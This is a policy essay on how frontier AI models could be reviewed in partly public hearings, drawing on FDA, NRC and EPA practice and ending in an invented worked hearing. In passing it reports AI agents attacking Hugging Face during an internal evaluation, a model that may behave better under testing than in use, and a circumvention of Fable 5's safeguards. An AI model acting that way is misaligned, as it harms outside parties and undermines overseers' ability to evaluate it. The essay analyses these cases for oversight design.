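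The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* accepts that these tests may be rigorous but argues that they are not independent of industry influence. A published summary can't settle that dispute if CAISI alone decides what goes into it.

Private audits appeal to people who want faster reviews and less political control. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors called independent verification organizations would check developers' safety claims. An auditor would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model (Sexton, *Check Before Launch*, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill has the same deadline, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model (Baker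 Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-funded body modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

The obvious weakness is that the companies pay their own auditors. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the firms whose securities they rated. Sexton also notes that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, did not require anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. An auditor could find a developer's paperwork in order without considering whether the model should be released.

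These options can be combined. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December, would require a license for advanced models and have independent organizations verify their safety.

### The bird flu papers

The main objection to public review is that dangerous details will leak or that readers will piece them together. The US government faced this problem with two papers on H5N1 bird flu, and its first solution, redaction, failed for a reason other than these.

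In 2011, two research groups with US government funding modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted its to *Nature*. Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, whether the journals should publish the papers.

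The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced this advice on December 20, 2011. The board also wanted the full papers to reach people with a legitimate need for them, such as scientists watching for dangerous mutations in countries where the virus was circulating.

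Officials found no workable legal way to do this. The papers were not classified, so if the government had held the missing parts to distribute them, anyone could have requested them under FOIA. Export controls were another obstacle. They generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish, but withholding the methods could have ended that exemption, and sending them abroad would then have required licenses.

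In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board met again, in private, on March 29 and 30. It voted 18 to 0 to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

The lack of a way to share the details was only one reason for the reversal. The revised papers also explained the risks and benefits more clearly, and the board had received new information about both. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters on Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result. Outsiders had difficulty judging his complaint because the meeting was closed.

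The case shows the risk of redacting details before deciding who may see them. An AI review would have an easier task in one respect, because fewer people would need the details. Flu laboratories around the world could have used the missing methods, whereas mainly reviewers and people who could fix the problem would need the details of most AI evaluations. If a test found a flaw in widely used software, for example, the software's maintainers would need the details but the public would not.

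Readers might still reconstruct hidden details from a public version, especially with help from a capable AI model. The bird flu case also shows that a general conclusion can be sensitive, because people who know that something is possible have more reason to try it. Criminals could similarly learn which model to steal or misuse from an announcement that it can help with a certain kind of attack. But developers already publish such conclusions in their system cards, so a hearing would add risk only if it revealed more.

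That danger applies mainly to public review. The risk of theft applies to any outside review, even one without public meetings, because each additional person or computer with access gives spies another target. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable espionage targets.

### Whether danger is a legal ground for secrecy

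FDA could close its meeting on RoxyBond because the drug's maker kept its test methods private. If the hazardous details in an AI evaluation aren't commercially protected in this way, federal reviewers may have no legal ground for withholding them.

The Government in the Sunshine Act lists ten grounds for closing a meeting (5 U.S.C. 552b(c)), and none covers information simply because it could help someone cause harm. An agency may close a meeting to protect properly classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, or some law enforcement records, including those whose release would endanger law enforcement personnel. FOIA's nine exemptions have a similar gap. One protects information whose release could endanger anyone's life or safety, but only in records compiled for law enforcement purposes.

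The Supreme Court refused to fill this gap in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (March 7, 2011). Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, had requested maps and data showing how far the effects of an explosion there might reach. The Navy refused because releasing them could threaten the safety of the base and its neighbors. The Navy relied on Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". Lower courts had long read the exemption to include internal documents that could help people break the law.

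The Court ruled against the Navy 8 to 1, holding that the exemption covers only matters such as hiring, pay and employee relations. Justice Kagan, who wrote the opinion, recognized the security concern but suggested other ways to address it, including classification and a new law. The Court also left the Navy free to argue that the law enforcement exemption applied.

How this affects an AI evaluation depends largely on where the information came from:

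- A developer's own tests will often qualify as confidential commercial information, if the developer keeps them private and their release would harm its business.
- A government institute can't use that exemption for tests it wrote itself, because the exemption covers only information obtained from someone outside the federal government. It may be able to classify them if their release would damage national security.
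- A university or nonprofit might give the government a dangerous test that has no commercial value. The government generally can't classify information that it doesn't own, produce or control, and the commercial exemption would not apply either.

Classification also has a cost. Committee members would need security clearances, which would exclude many independent experts or delay their appointment.

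The FOIA problem affects any review, open or closed, in which a federal agency holds the records. The open-meeting problem arises only if the government uses an advisory committee. Neither law covers a private auditor, so using one avoids both problems, but the public then has no legal right to the auditor's records.

Congress could solve both problems with one narrow statute, because FOIA and the Sunshine Act both allow secrecy that another law specifically requires or defines. It passed a similar law in December 2011, less than ten months after *Milner*. That law lets the Defense Department withhold certain security information about critical military infrastructure if it finds that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reason for secrecy. A law on AI evaluations could include the same test to prevent officials from hiding embarrassing results by calling them dangerous.

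### Eleven weeks to prepare for a meeting

FDA's timetable for a meeting with redacted materials begins 55 business days beforehand, or about 77 calendar days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 60 days later, on September 22. If a committee had started FDA's timetable on the day Opus 5 came out, it would have met on October 13, three weeks after the release of Opus 5.5. Reviewing models before release would avoid this problem, but it could delay every new model by almost three months.

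Sexton raises the same concern about government review in general, noting that developers release models every few months while FDA can take years to act. Private auditors also need time to run tests and read records. A public review takes additional time to announce the meeting, settle the redactions and let outsiders read the documents.

But much of that time is for redactions, and a sponsor with nothing to redact can submit its document about a month before the meeting. Gottheimer's bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30, and Hassabis suggests a review of up to 30 days. A public meeting needs only 15 days' notice, so it could fit into such a period if the developer had its public document ready on the first day.

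A committee also doesn't need to start over with each model. It could review a developer's tests and thresholds once, as FDA's device panel discussed the design of studies of multi-cancer tests in 2023. It could then meet again when tests of a new model produced a worrying result or the developer changed the tests. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators certify a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model at one moment soon goes out of date.

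A company can't sell a new drug until FDA approves it, however long that takes. But MeriTalk reports that under Gottheimer's bill, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. An understaffed agency would then approve models by default, and any public hearing it had not yet held would come too late to influence the release.

### Judging results without agreed endpoints

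A drug trial has endpoints, the outcomes used to judge whether the drug works and is safe. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA and the developer agree on them before the trial begins. An advisory committee can then compare the results with a standard set in advance. AI developers often set their own thresholds and may leave them vague, as Zvi Mowshowitz complained about Claude Mythos 5.2.

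*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the mismatch between drug risks and AI risks as perhaps the greatest obstacle to FDA-style approval. When a drug might damage the liver, reviewers know how to measure the damage, how it can progress and how it could affect the patient, and they can estimate its frequency from large samples. Nobody has comparable data on how often an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe, and some possible catastrophes have never happened.

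Testers trying to imagine what might go wrong may all miss the same thing. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testing has the further problem that a model may behave better during tests than in use.

This objection applies to any outside review. A private auditor with full access to a model would still have to decide how much help with a weapon is too much, and holding the review in private would not make the answer clearer.

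Public discussion of thresholds might help, because a threshold is usually much less dangerous to disclose than the test questions behind it. A committee could publicly debate whether a test should compare people using the model with people working alone, and how large a difference would justify restrictions. Outside statisticians and biologists could object to the proposal before the developer saw its results. Drug committees are also useful when endpoints are disputed, as at the eteplirsen meeting.

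But such a committee should be wary of voting on whether a model is "safe". If the members disagree about what they are measuring, a vote of 8 to 5 may suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A published explanation of what each member found convincing or missing would be more useful to the agency.

FDA did not begin with today's methods either. Carpenter and Ezell note that the 1906 drug law let the government inspect and remove products but not approve most of them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Clinical trials, statistics and pharmacology developed alongside these powers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because regulators learned much of this from drug disasters that harmed many people. A severe enough AI failure might leave no chance to correct the rules afterwards.

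### Harm before release

An unapproved drug on a company's shelf poses little threat to the public, but an unreleased AI model can be dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell note that someone could steal it, and a developer can lose control of it during training or testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that used an unreleased model, so a hearing just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

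The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems after certain incidents. The bill might not cover a similar attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing.

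Several proposals would start the review earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to notify regulators before large training runs, and the SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally. FDA also reviews a company's plans before the company tests a new drug on people. Its advisory committees usually meet much later, when the company has results to discuss.

This objection therefore counts against any review tied to release, whether public or closed. For continuous supervision, evaluators working inside the company are better than a committee that meets for a day. They could notice a dangerous result during training and ask the developer to stop, whereas a committee that first had to publish a notice would be too late.

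A committee could still discuss the evaluators' findings in public. It could review an AI incident much as FDA's advisers reviewed Opana ER after it went on sale. It could ask whether the developer had ignored earlier warnings and whether its planned changes were adequate, a question that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover.

### Who can refuse a model in December 2026

In early December 2026, no US agency had general legal authority to approve or refuse frontier models as FDA can for drugs. White House officials had given conflicting signals. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said models should be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Tech Jack Solutions. In July, the departing AI adviser Sriram Krishnan said the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says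 Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 is closer to Krishnan's position. It directs agencies to create a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Yet the government has held back models. On June 12, it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. Sexton reports that the administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration later permitted a full launch, which the Center for American Progress cites as evidence that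 government approval has become an established practice.

This informal control gives companies and the public little idea of what evidence the government wants. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office. A public hearing would have required officials to present their reasons and allowed Anthropic to answer them, though it would not have settled whether Fable 5 was safe.

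The September accord between Trump and the heads of leading technology companies is also voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on internal and external auditors. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The stronger proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

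An outside review without legal power over AI developers depends on their cooperation. A company can refuse to take part, limit what reviewers see or withdraw when the findings become uncomfortable. Sponsors in FDA reviews have a strong reason to cooperate because they need approval for the current product and expect to apply for others later. AI developers have weaker reasons, though the threat of another sudden export order may be one.

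Still, a public hearing can be useful even if the agency holding it can't refuse approval. The biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers could not forbid publication, but the authors and journals waited for months while the government considered the matter. Under FACA, an agency can create an advisory committee without a new act of Congress if its head formally finds that doing so is in the public interest. The Commerce Department could therefore try public hearings with willing developers now, although the companies that most need scrutiny probably wouldn't take part.

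Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech looks like unconstitutional censorship before publication. If courts agreed, they could strike down a licensing system whether its reviews were public or secret. A committee that only advised would be much easier to defend, because developers could release their models regardless of its advice.

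Legal power would not guarantee a good review. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator would also need many more people. Sexton says CAISI's budget is $15 million and thinks it needs $100 million or more a year. If Congress wanted public hearings on AI, it would have to say when the regulator must hold them, since FDA can usually choose not to.

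## A worked plan for a partly public hearing on an AI model

Suppose that in early 2027 a developer called Larkfield tests a new model on six biology tasks. Under its published policy, a model reaches the danger threshold if, with safeguards switched off, it succeeds in at least 60% of attempts on at least four of the tasks. The model exceeds 60% on three tasks and scores 58% on a fourth, so Larkfield concludes that it is below the threshold. The company, model, hearing and numbers are all invented.

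The plan also assumes two laws that don't exist. One requires a hearing when results are this close. The other lets the Commerce Department withhold hazardous details and discuss them in a closed session with selected outsiders present.

### A 30-day calendar

FDA starts preparing for a meeting that involves redacted documents 55 business days in advance. Larkfield files its results 18 business days before its open session.

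| Date in 2027 | Step | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1 | Larkfield files its results, with complete and public versions of its briefing document. | FDA, with a new trigger |
| Wednesday, March 3 | The panel, a challenger and vetted representatives receive the complete version. | FDA for the panel; new for the challenger; nuclear hearings for the representatives |
| Monday, March 8 | The Federal Register publishes the notice, with draft questions and the times of both closed sessions. | FACA and FDA; publishing draft questions is new |
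| Tuesday, March 9 | A redaction officer rules on Larkfield's deletions. | New |
| Thursday, March 11 | Commerce posts the public version and final questions. Reading rooms open. | FDA for posting; chemical accident rules for the rooms |
| Thursday, March 18 | The challenger's written case appears in coded form. Public comments and requests to speak are due. | New for the challenger; FDA for the public |
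| Monday, March 22 | Larkfield replies to the challenger in writing. | New |
| Wednesday, March 24 | The first closed session takes place. | FDA |
| Thursday, March 25 | The panel holds the open session, a short second closed session and the votes. | FDA, with a second closed session added |
| Monday, March 29 | Members publish their reasons. | New |
| Wednesday, March 31 | Commerce publishes its decision. | New |

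The public gets nine full business days with the documents before the open session, compared with FDA's minimum of two. The plan saves time mostly by requiring the developer to have its file ready on the first day and by not letting it negotiate redactions.

The short calendar leaves no time to repeat the tests in a second laboratory or recruit people to attempt the tasks without the model. Experts who haven't already passed a background check can't see the closed material. A developer that loses a ruling on redactions has little time to go to court, so the plan keeps disputed passages out of public view during an appeal but lets the hearing continue. If the panel needs evidence that nobody can produce in a month, it should say so and leave the question unresolved.

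### Calling the hearing

FDA can usually choose whether to hold a meeting, but under this plan a hearing is compulsory if a model is one task short of the threshold and within ten percentage points of the pass mark on that task. A developer could design its tests so that the scores stay just outside this margin, so Commerce can also call a hearing based on other results. Because a fixed rule may require some pointless hearings, Commerce can cancel a compulsory one, but only if it publishes its reasons.

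The office that convenes the hearing is separate from CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests models in cooperation with developers. CAISI presents its own results as a witness. A test result, not a release date, triggers the hearing, because a developer can lose control of a model it has never released.

A series of models scoring 49% on the deciding task, or a change to the threshold shortly before a test, would suggest that developers are avoiding the trigger.

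### Writing the questions

Commerce could simply ask whether the model is safe. Everyone would understand the question, but members would answer it according to their own ideas of acceptable risk. A very narrow question avoids that problem but can miss the main dispute, as in FDA's review of deramiocel. Commerce settles on three questions:

1. Did Larkfield apply its published threshold as written?
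2. Is the evidence strong enough to treat the model as below the threshold?
3. Do the six tasks cover the ability that the threshold is meant to detect?

Members can answer yes, no or "unable to say". Larkfield, the challenger and the public have until March 10 to object to the drafts. If Commerce had asked only the first question, Larkfield could have won a unanimous vote with a badly designed test. It would also be a bad sign if a member explained a vote by saying that the question left no way to express the real objection.

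### Sorting the file

Larkfield's file has ten main items. The convening office sorts them by asking what a reader could do with each one.

| Item | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The threshold and the date Larkfield adopted it | Public | Readers need it to check the conclusion |
| 2. Number of attempts, time limits and general types of tools | Public | It describes the test without describing the tasks |
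| 3. Graders' qualifications and how often they disagreed | Public | It shows how reliable the scores are |
| 4. A memo by two employees who dispute the conclusion | Public, except for task details | Embarrassment is not a ground for secrecy |
| 5. The model's results on each task | Coded | The numbers are harmless without the task names |
| 6. Human specialists' results on the same tasks | Coded | They show how hard each task is |
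| 7. Success rates of different ways around the safeguards | Coded | The methods could help an attacker |
| 8. Task instructions and answer key | Closed | Danger to others |
| 9. Records of the model's attempts | Closed | Danger to others |
| 10. Training methods | Closed | Commercial secrecy |

Putting all the results in the closed category would be safer and quicker, but it would leave almost nothing to discuss at the public hearing. Coding them instead could let readers combine clues and identify a task. Before the document is posted, a small team that doesn't know the codes tries to work them out, using a capable AI model on an isolated computer. If the team succeeds, the office removes the clues that helped.

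Each deletion gets one main reason. If a developer claims both danger and commercial secrecy for most of its deletions, it may be using safety as an excuse to protect itself from competitors or critics.

### Ruling on the redactions

FDA's own staff decide which deletions to accept. An AI agency that depends on developers for access might give in too easily, so the plan gives that decision to a redaction officer, an administrative judge on loan from another agency and advised by a biologist. Larkfield proposes deletions, and the challenger and vetted representatives can contest them by March 5.

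If the adviser finds a serious danger in a passage, it stays closed even if the judge disagrees, because the judge may know little biology and publication cannot be undone. The panel still reads the passage, and the final decision records the disagreement.

In the invented case, Larkfield wants to withhold the employees' entire memo as dangerous and commercially sensitive. The officer asks which reason applies to each sentence, then releases everything except two sentences that describe a task. The published part shows that graders failed some otherwise correct answers to task C because the model had saved them in the wrong file format.

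If an officer accepts every deletion a developer requests, the developer may have chosen the deletions carefully, or the officer may not have checked them closely enough. Readers can tell which only if the officer publishes reasons for the decisions on contested deletions.

### How nuclear hearings let opponents see secrets

FDA can't admit a single outside critic to a closed session without opening it to everyone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses U.S. nuclear facilities, however, has a way to show secret documents to people who oppose a license.

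The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Louisiana Energy Services, LLC, dba Urenco USA; National Enrichment Facility* (2025) sets out the procedure for Urenco's application to work with more highly enriched uranium in parts of its New Mexico plant. The NRC withheld three of the application's six enclosures, but the notice lists all six by title, so an opponent knows what to ask for.

The order covers two kinds of secrets. Sensitive unclassified information includes business secrets and some security details. Safeguards Information is a stricter category for nuclear security. Access works as follows:

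1. **Request.** Within 10 days of the notice, the person writes to the NRC, explains how the license could harm their interests and says why the public documents aren't enough. For Safeguards Information, the request must name everyone who will see it, connect it to a specific objection and show that the person, or an expert helping them, has the technical skill to use it.
2. **Background check.** Each person who wants Safeguards Information also fills in a background questionnaire, gives fingerprints and pays $369, unless an exemption applies.
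3. **First decision.** NRC staff have 10 days to decide whether the person needs the information and is likely to qualify as a party to the case.
4. **Conditions.** The person may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement or accept a protective order, which sets binding terms for handling the documents. Someone with Safeguards Information must store it securely or read it at an approved site.
5. **Objections.** The person normally has 25 days after getting access to file objections based on the material.

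If the staff refuse access because they find that the person doesn't need the information, the person has five days to challenge the refusal before the hearing's presiding officer or another judge. If releasing sensitive unclassified information would harm a company's separate interests, the company also has five days to challenge a decision to grant access. Before the NRC rejects someone as untrustworthy, it must show that person the records it relied on and give them a chance to correct mistakes.

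Mondaq's *SUNSI You Later* (2021) explains that the NRC's standing rules provide for these orders and for appeals against them. The agency used similar orders for a plant making fuel for advanced reactors (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2023) and for a change at the Grand Gulf power station (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025). These orders are evidence that the NRC regularly offers access, but they don't show how many people ask for it, how many get it or whether it has changed a licensing decision.

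The main obstacle to copying the procedure is time. The Urenco schedule gives staff until day 40 to prepare the terms for sensitive unclassified information, but until day 190 for Safeguards Information because of background checks. Larkfield's whole hearing takes 30 days. Commerce would therefore have to vet a pool of experts before anyone knew which model they would examine, and renew their clearances regularly.

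The NRC is also trying to speed up its hearings. Its new rules apply to cases announced from December 3, 2026, and it expects the simplest contested cases to finish in under six months, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). If it kept the 190-day target in such a case, the hearing could end before an opponent had permission to read the secret documents.

To save time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) no longer requires its staff to compile a hearing file. The NRC argued in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the proposal that led to the new rules, that the file was a burden and that its online library already held most of the documents. An AI regulator couldn't make the second argument, since almost none of a developer's test records are online. The NRC also decided to begin hearings before its staff finish their technical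 review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that a hearing could start within weeks. In Larkfield's calendar, the challenger and the redaction officer similarly work at the same time.

The plan drops the NRC's requirement that anyone joining a nuclear case show that the license could harm them in particular, for instance because they live near the plant. A dangerous biological model could threaten everyone, so this test would exclude nearly everybody or nobody. Commerce instead picks six representatives from the vetted pool for their expertise and excludes anyone who works for a competitor. Once the representatives have read the closed material, they can't discuss it with their own organizations. Some critics may therefore refuse to join so that they can speak freely about what is public.

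### Reading rooms for chemical accident scenarios

US companies that handle dangerous chemicals must work out how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach in an accident. Neighbors have a strong interest in these scenarios, but so might someone planning an attack. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), still in force in August 2026, gives the public different amounts of detail in different places:

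- **Online.** Anyone can look up assumptions such as the wind speed, the concentration of the chemical and the equipment that would limit a release. EPA, the Environmental Protection Agency, describes the online items as posing the least serious criminal risk.
- **By address.** A separate tool tells people whether an address might lie inside the danger zone of one or more facilities.
- **On paper.** The full scenarios are available in at least 50 reading rooms across the country and its territories. Visitors can't remove or photocopy them, but EPA lets them take notes.

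A visitor can read about up to 10 facilities a month anywhere in the country after showing government photo identification, signing in and certifying that they haven't passed the limit. If they show where they live or work, they can also read about any facility in that emergency-planning district and any facility outside it whose danger zone reaches the district. The rooms keep their records for no more than three years, and federal rooms generally can't index the sign-in sheets by name.

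Local emergency planners may show people the scenarios for nearby facilities without checking identification, limiting the number or keeping records. Officials and approved researchers face criminal and civil penalties if they release the scenarios improperly, but the rule doesn't impose the same ban on an ordinary visitor who takes notes.

The monthly limit slows anyone trying to build a national list of targets. One person would need 100 months to read about 1,000 facilities, though ten people working together would need only ten months. The government could count visitors from the sign-in sheets, but the rule doesn't require it to publish the totals, so the rule's survival since 2000 isn't evidence that many people use the rooms.

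The rooms would be a poor place for Larkfield's task instructions. A scenario for one chemical plant is mainly useful to someone interested in that plant, but a visitor could copy a short dangerous method into a notebook and use it anywhere. The plan instead uses the rooms for an intermediate version of the file, with a paragraph on the general purpose of each task. Specialists who don't want to be vetted can use this version to look for gaps in the tests. The redaction officer leaves out the paragraph on task C because even a general description would point to a dangerous step.

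If the rooms open only in Washington, or only after the deadline for comments, they won't help most outside experts.

### Giving someone the job of arguing the other side

The challenger must make the strongest honest case that the model has reached the threshold, much as FDA's drug center argued against Makena. The convening office picks the challenger from the vetted pool and pays for the work from a fee charged to all large developers, so Larkfield can't reward a challenger for going easy on it.

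The challenger can read the complete file, run the model, ask Larkfield for specific records and question its staff. The challenger must also disclose evidence that helps Larkfield. Larkfield presents its own case, and CAISI gives an assessment without having to take a side.

An assigned challenger could exaggerate weak objections, and members may discount an argument if they know someone was assigned to make it. But without a challenger, panel members would have to find every flaw themselves in a few weeks of part-time reading. Requiring a written case reduces the advantage of a good speaker, because it gives Larkfield time to check the claims.

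After reading the memo, the challenger asks for all 21 failed attempts at task C. In four of them, the only fault was the file format. If the graders had accepted those answers, the model would have succeeded in 33 of 50 attempts, or 66%, and reached the threshold. Larkfield replies that it published the format rule before the test and should not have to change it afterwards.

A challenger who asks for no new records and only repeats the public document isn't doing the job. Outsiders should also be concerned if former challengers regularly take jobs with developers.

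### The closed session

As with the opioid tablets, the first closed session comes before the open one so that the panel knows what the codes mean. Holding the open session first might shorten the closed part, but the panel couldn't follow the coded results. A second closed session of up to 45 minutes covers questions raised in the open session.

Members, the challenger, the six representatives, CAISI's testers and a limited number of Larkfield's staff attend. The representatives may ask questions through the chair. For two and a half hours, they examine the tasks, the answers and the graders' decisions. When they turn to whether a 60% pass mark is sensible, the chair stops the discussion and moves it to the open session, because that question doesn't depend on hazardous details.

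The office publishes a list of the subjects discussed in the closed session and the time spent on each. If the panel spent an hour there on Larkfield's general approach to safety, it closed more of the hearing than it needed to.

### The coded open session

Larkfield presents the results under the letters A to F. The model made 50 attempts at each task with its safeguards off and 50 with them on. Ten specialists also tried each task once without the model.

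| Task | Successes with safeguards off | Rate | At least 60%? | Successes with safeguards on | Specialists who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 of 50 | 88% | Yes | 3 of 50 | 9 of 10 |
| B | 37 of 50 | 74% | Yes | 1 of 50 | 7 of 10 |
| C | 29 of 50 | 58% | No | 0 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| D | 33 of 50 | 66% | Yes | 2 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| E | 12 of 50 | 24% | No | 0 of 50 | 1 of 10 |
| F | 6 of 50 | 12% | No | 0 of 50 | 0 of 10 |

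Anyone can check that Larkfield applied its rule as written, since three tasks passed and the rule requires four. They can also see that the result was close, since one more success on task C would have made it 30 of 50, exactly 60%.

An outside statistician can work out how much the score for task C might vary by chance. With a success rate of *p* in *n* attempts, an approximate 95% interval is

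*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For task C, this is 0.58 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50), or 0.58 ± 0.14, which is a range of about 44% to 72%. So the test doesn't establish whether the model's success rate over many attempts would be above or below 60%. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points on either side would take roughly 375 attempts. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and it covers only chance variation, so a grading mistake or a badly chosen task could make the true uncertainty larger.

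With safeguards on, none of the 50 attempts succeeded, but a more exact method for small counts gives an upper limit of about 7% for the success rate. If the true rate were 2%, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Only two specialists managed task C, so it is probably difficult, but readers can't check whether it is necessary for causing harm. If C is the step that usually stops people, a score of 58% is alarming even though the model fell short of the overall threshold. The score matters much less if there is an easy way around C. Readers also can't tell whether Larkfield left out an important seventh task.

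CAISI's testers and the challenger each tell the panel in private what they think about both points. In public, they state whether they think C is critical and how confident they are, without explaining what C is. People learn more from this than from the table, though they still have to trust the speakers. Readers can't make even the basic checks if the codes change from one document to another, or if Larkfield shows only the average success rate of 54%.

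### Public statements

The public hearing follows the coded presentations. Up to 12 speakers get five minutes each, in person or by video, and Commerce pays travel costs for those who need help. As at FDA, the company under review can't use this time. Unlike FDA, the plan requires speakers to disclose financial ties and lets members ask about them.

The plan fills six speaking places by lottery and lets the vetted representatives fill the other six from the remaining applicants. Larkfield's supporters could flood a lottery for all the places with applications, and Commerce might leave out its strongest critics if it chose the speakers itself.

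A speaker might guess what a code means or describe a dangerous method. The webcast therefore runs on a ten-minute delay so the redaction officer can cut a passage before it airs. The officer must publish the time and length of each cut, and nobody may confirm or deny a guess.

One speaker points out that the interval for task C includes 60%. Another asks whether any task covers a particular stage of laboratory work. Members can't answer in public, so they discuss the question in the second closed session. They then report that the six tasks leave a gap, but they disagree about its importance.

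If no speaker mentions a specific result, the public documents may have come out too late or contained too little. The hearing also fails if speakers raise good questions and neither the panel nor Larkfield answers them.

### Reasoned votes and the decision

The 11 members vote on each question and have until March 29 to publish up to a page of reasons. They must say which evidence persuaded them, whether it came from the open or closed session, and what would have changed their minds. Votes can make a complicated judgment look simple, but without them Commerce could describe the panel's advice however it liked.

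| Question | Yes | No | Unable to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Larkfield apply its threshold as written? | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the evidence strong enough to treat the model as below it? | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Do the tasks cover the relevant ability? | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Of the eight members who voted no on the second question, five rely on the uncertainty in task C, which anyone can check, and three rely mainly on answers they read in the closed session. If all 11 members had given nearly identical reasons, readers might suspect that someone else had written those reasons.

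Commerce accepts the panel's advice. It orders Larkfield to use the safeguards it promised for a model above the threshold, at least until it has run 325 more attempts at task C. The restriction ends only if the whole 95% interval for the combined 375 attempts lies below 60%, which would require a success rate below about 55%. Larkfield objects that its policy did not mention intervals. Commerce replies that a model this close to the threshold should not benefit from a small sample. If Commerce had rejected the panel's advice, it would have had to answer the members' main reasons.

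The decision also states what Commerce kept secret and why. Of the 412 pages in the complete file, Commerce published 251 in full and 63 in coded form. It withheld the other 98 (24%), 71 as dangerous and 27 as commercially sensitive. Commerce lists the withheld pages by subject, because a decision that cited only "confidential information" would leave the public no better informed than a closed review. It also promises to review the deletions after a year. Page counts can mislead, because one missing page may matter more than 50 others, so the challenger adds a statement on whether the public version gives a fair picture of the evidence.

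### Was it a real test or a display?

An outsider should be able to answer these questions from the public record:

- Did a rule written before the results require the hearing?
- Could the panel have rejected the developer's claim, and did each question ask only one thing?
- Did someone independent of the developer rule on the redactions and explain the disputed ones?
- Did the challenger get records that the developer had not picked?
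- Did people have time to read the documents before the deadline for comments?
- Can an outsider recalculate the main result and compare it with a threshold set in advance?
- Did the developer or the panel answer the best objection from the public?
- Do the members' reasons show which votes depended on closed evidence?
- Does the decision say how much the agency withheld, why, and what result would have led to a different outcome?
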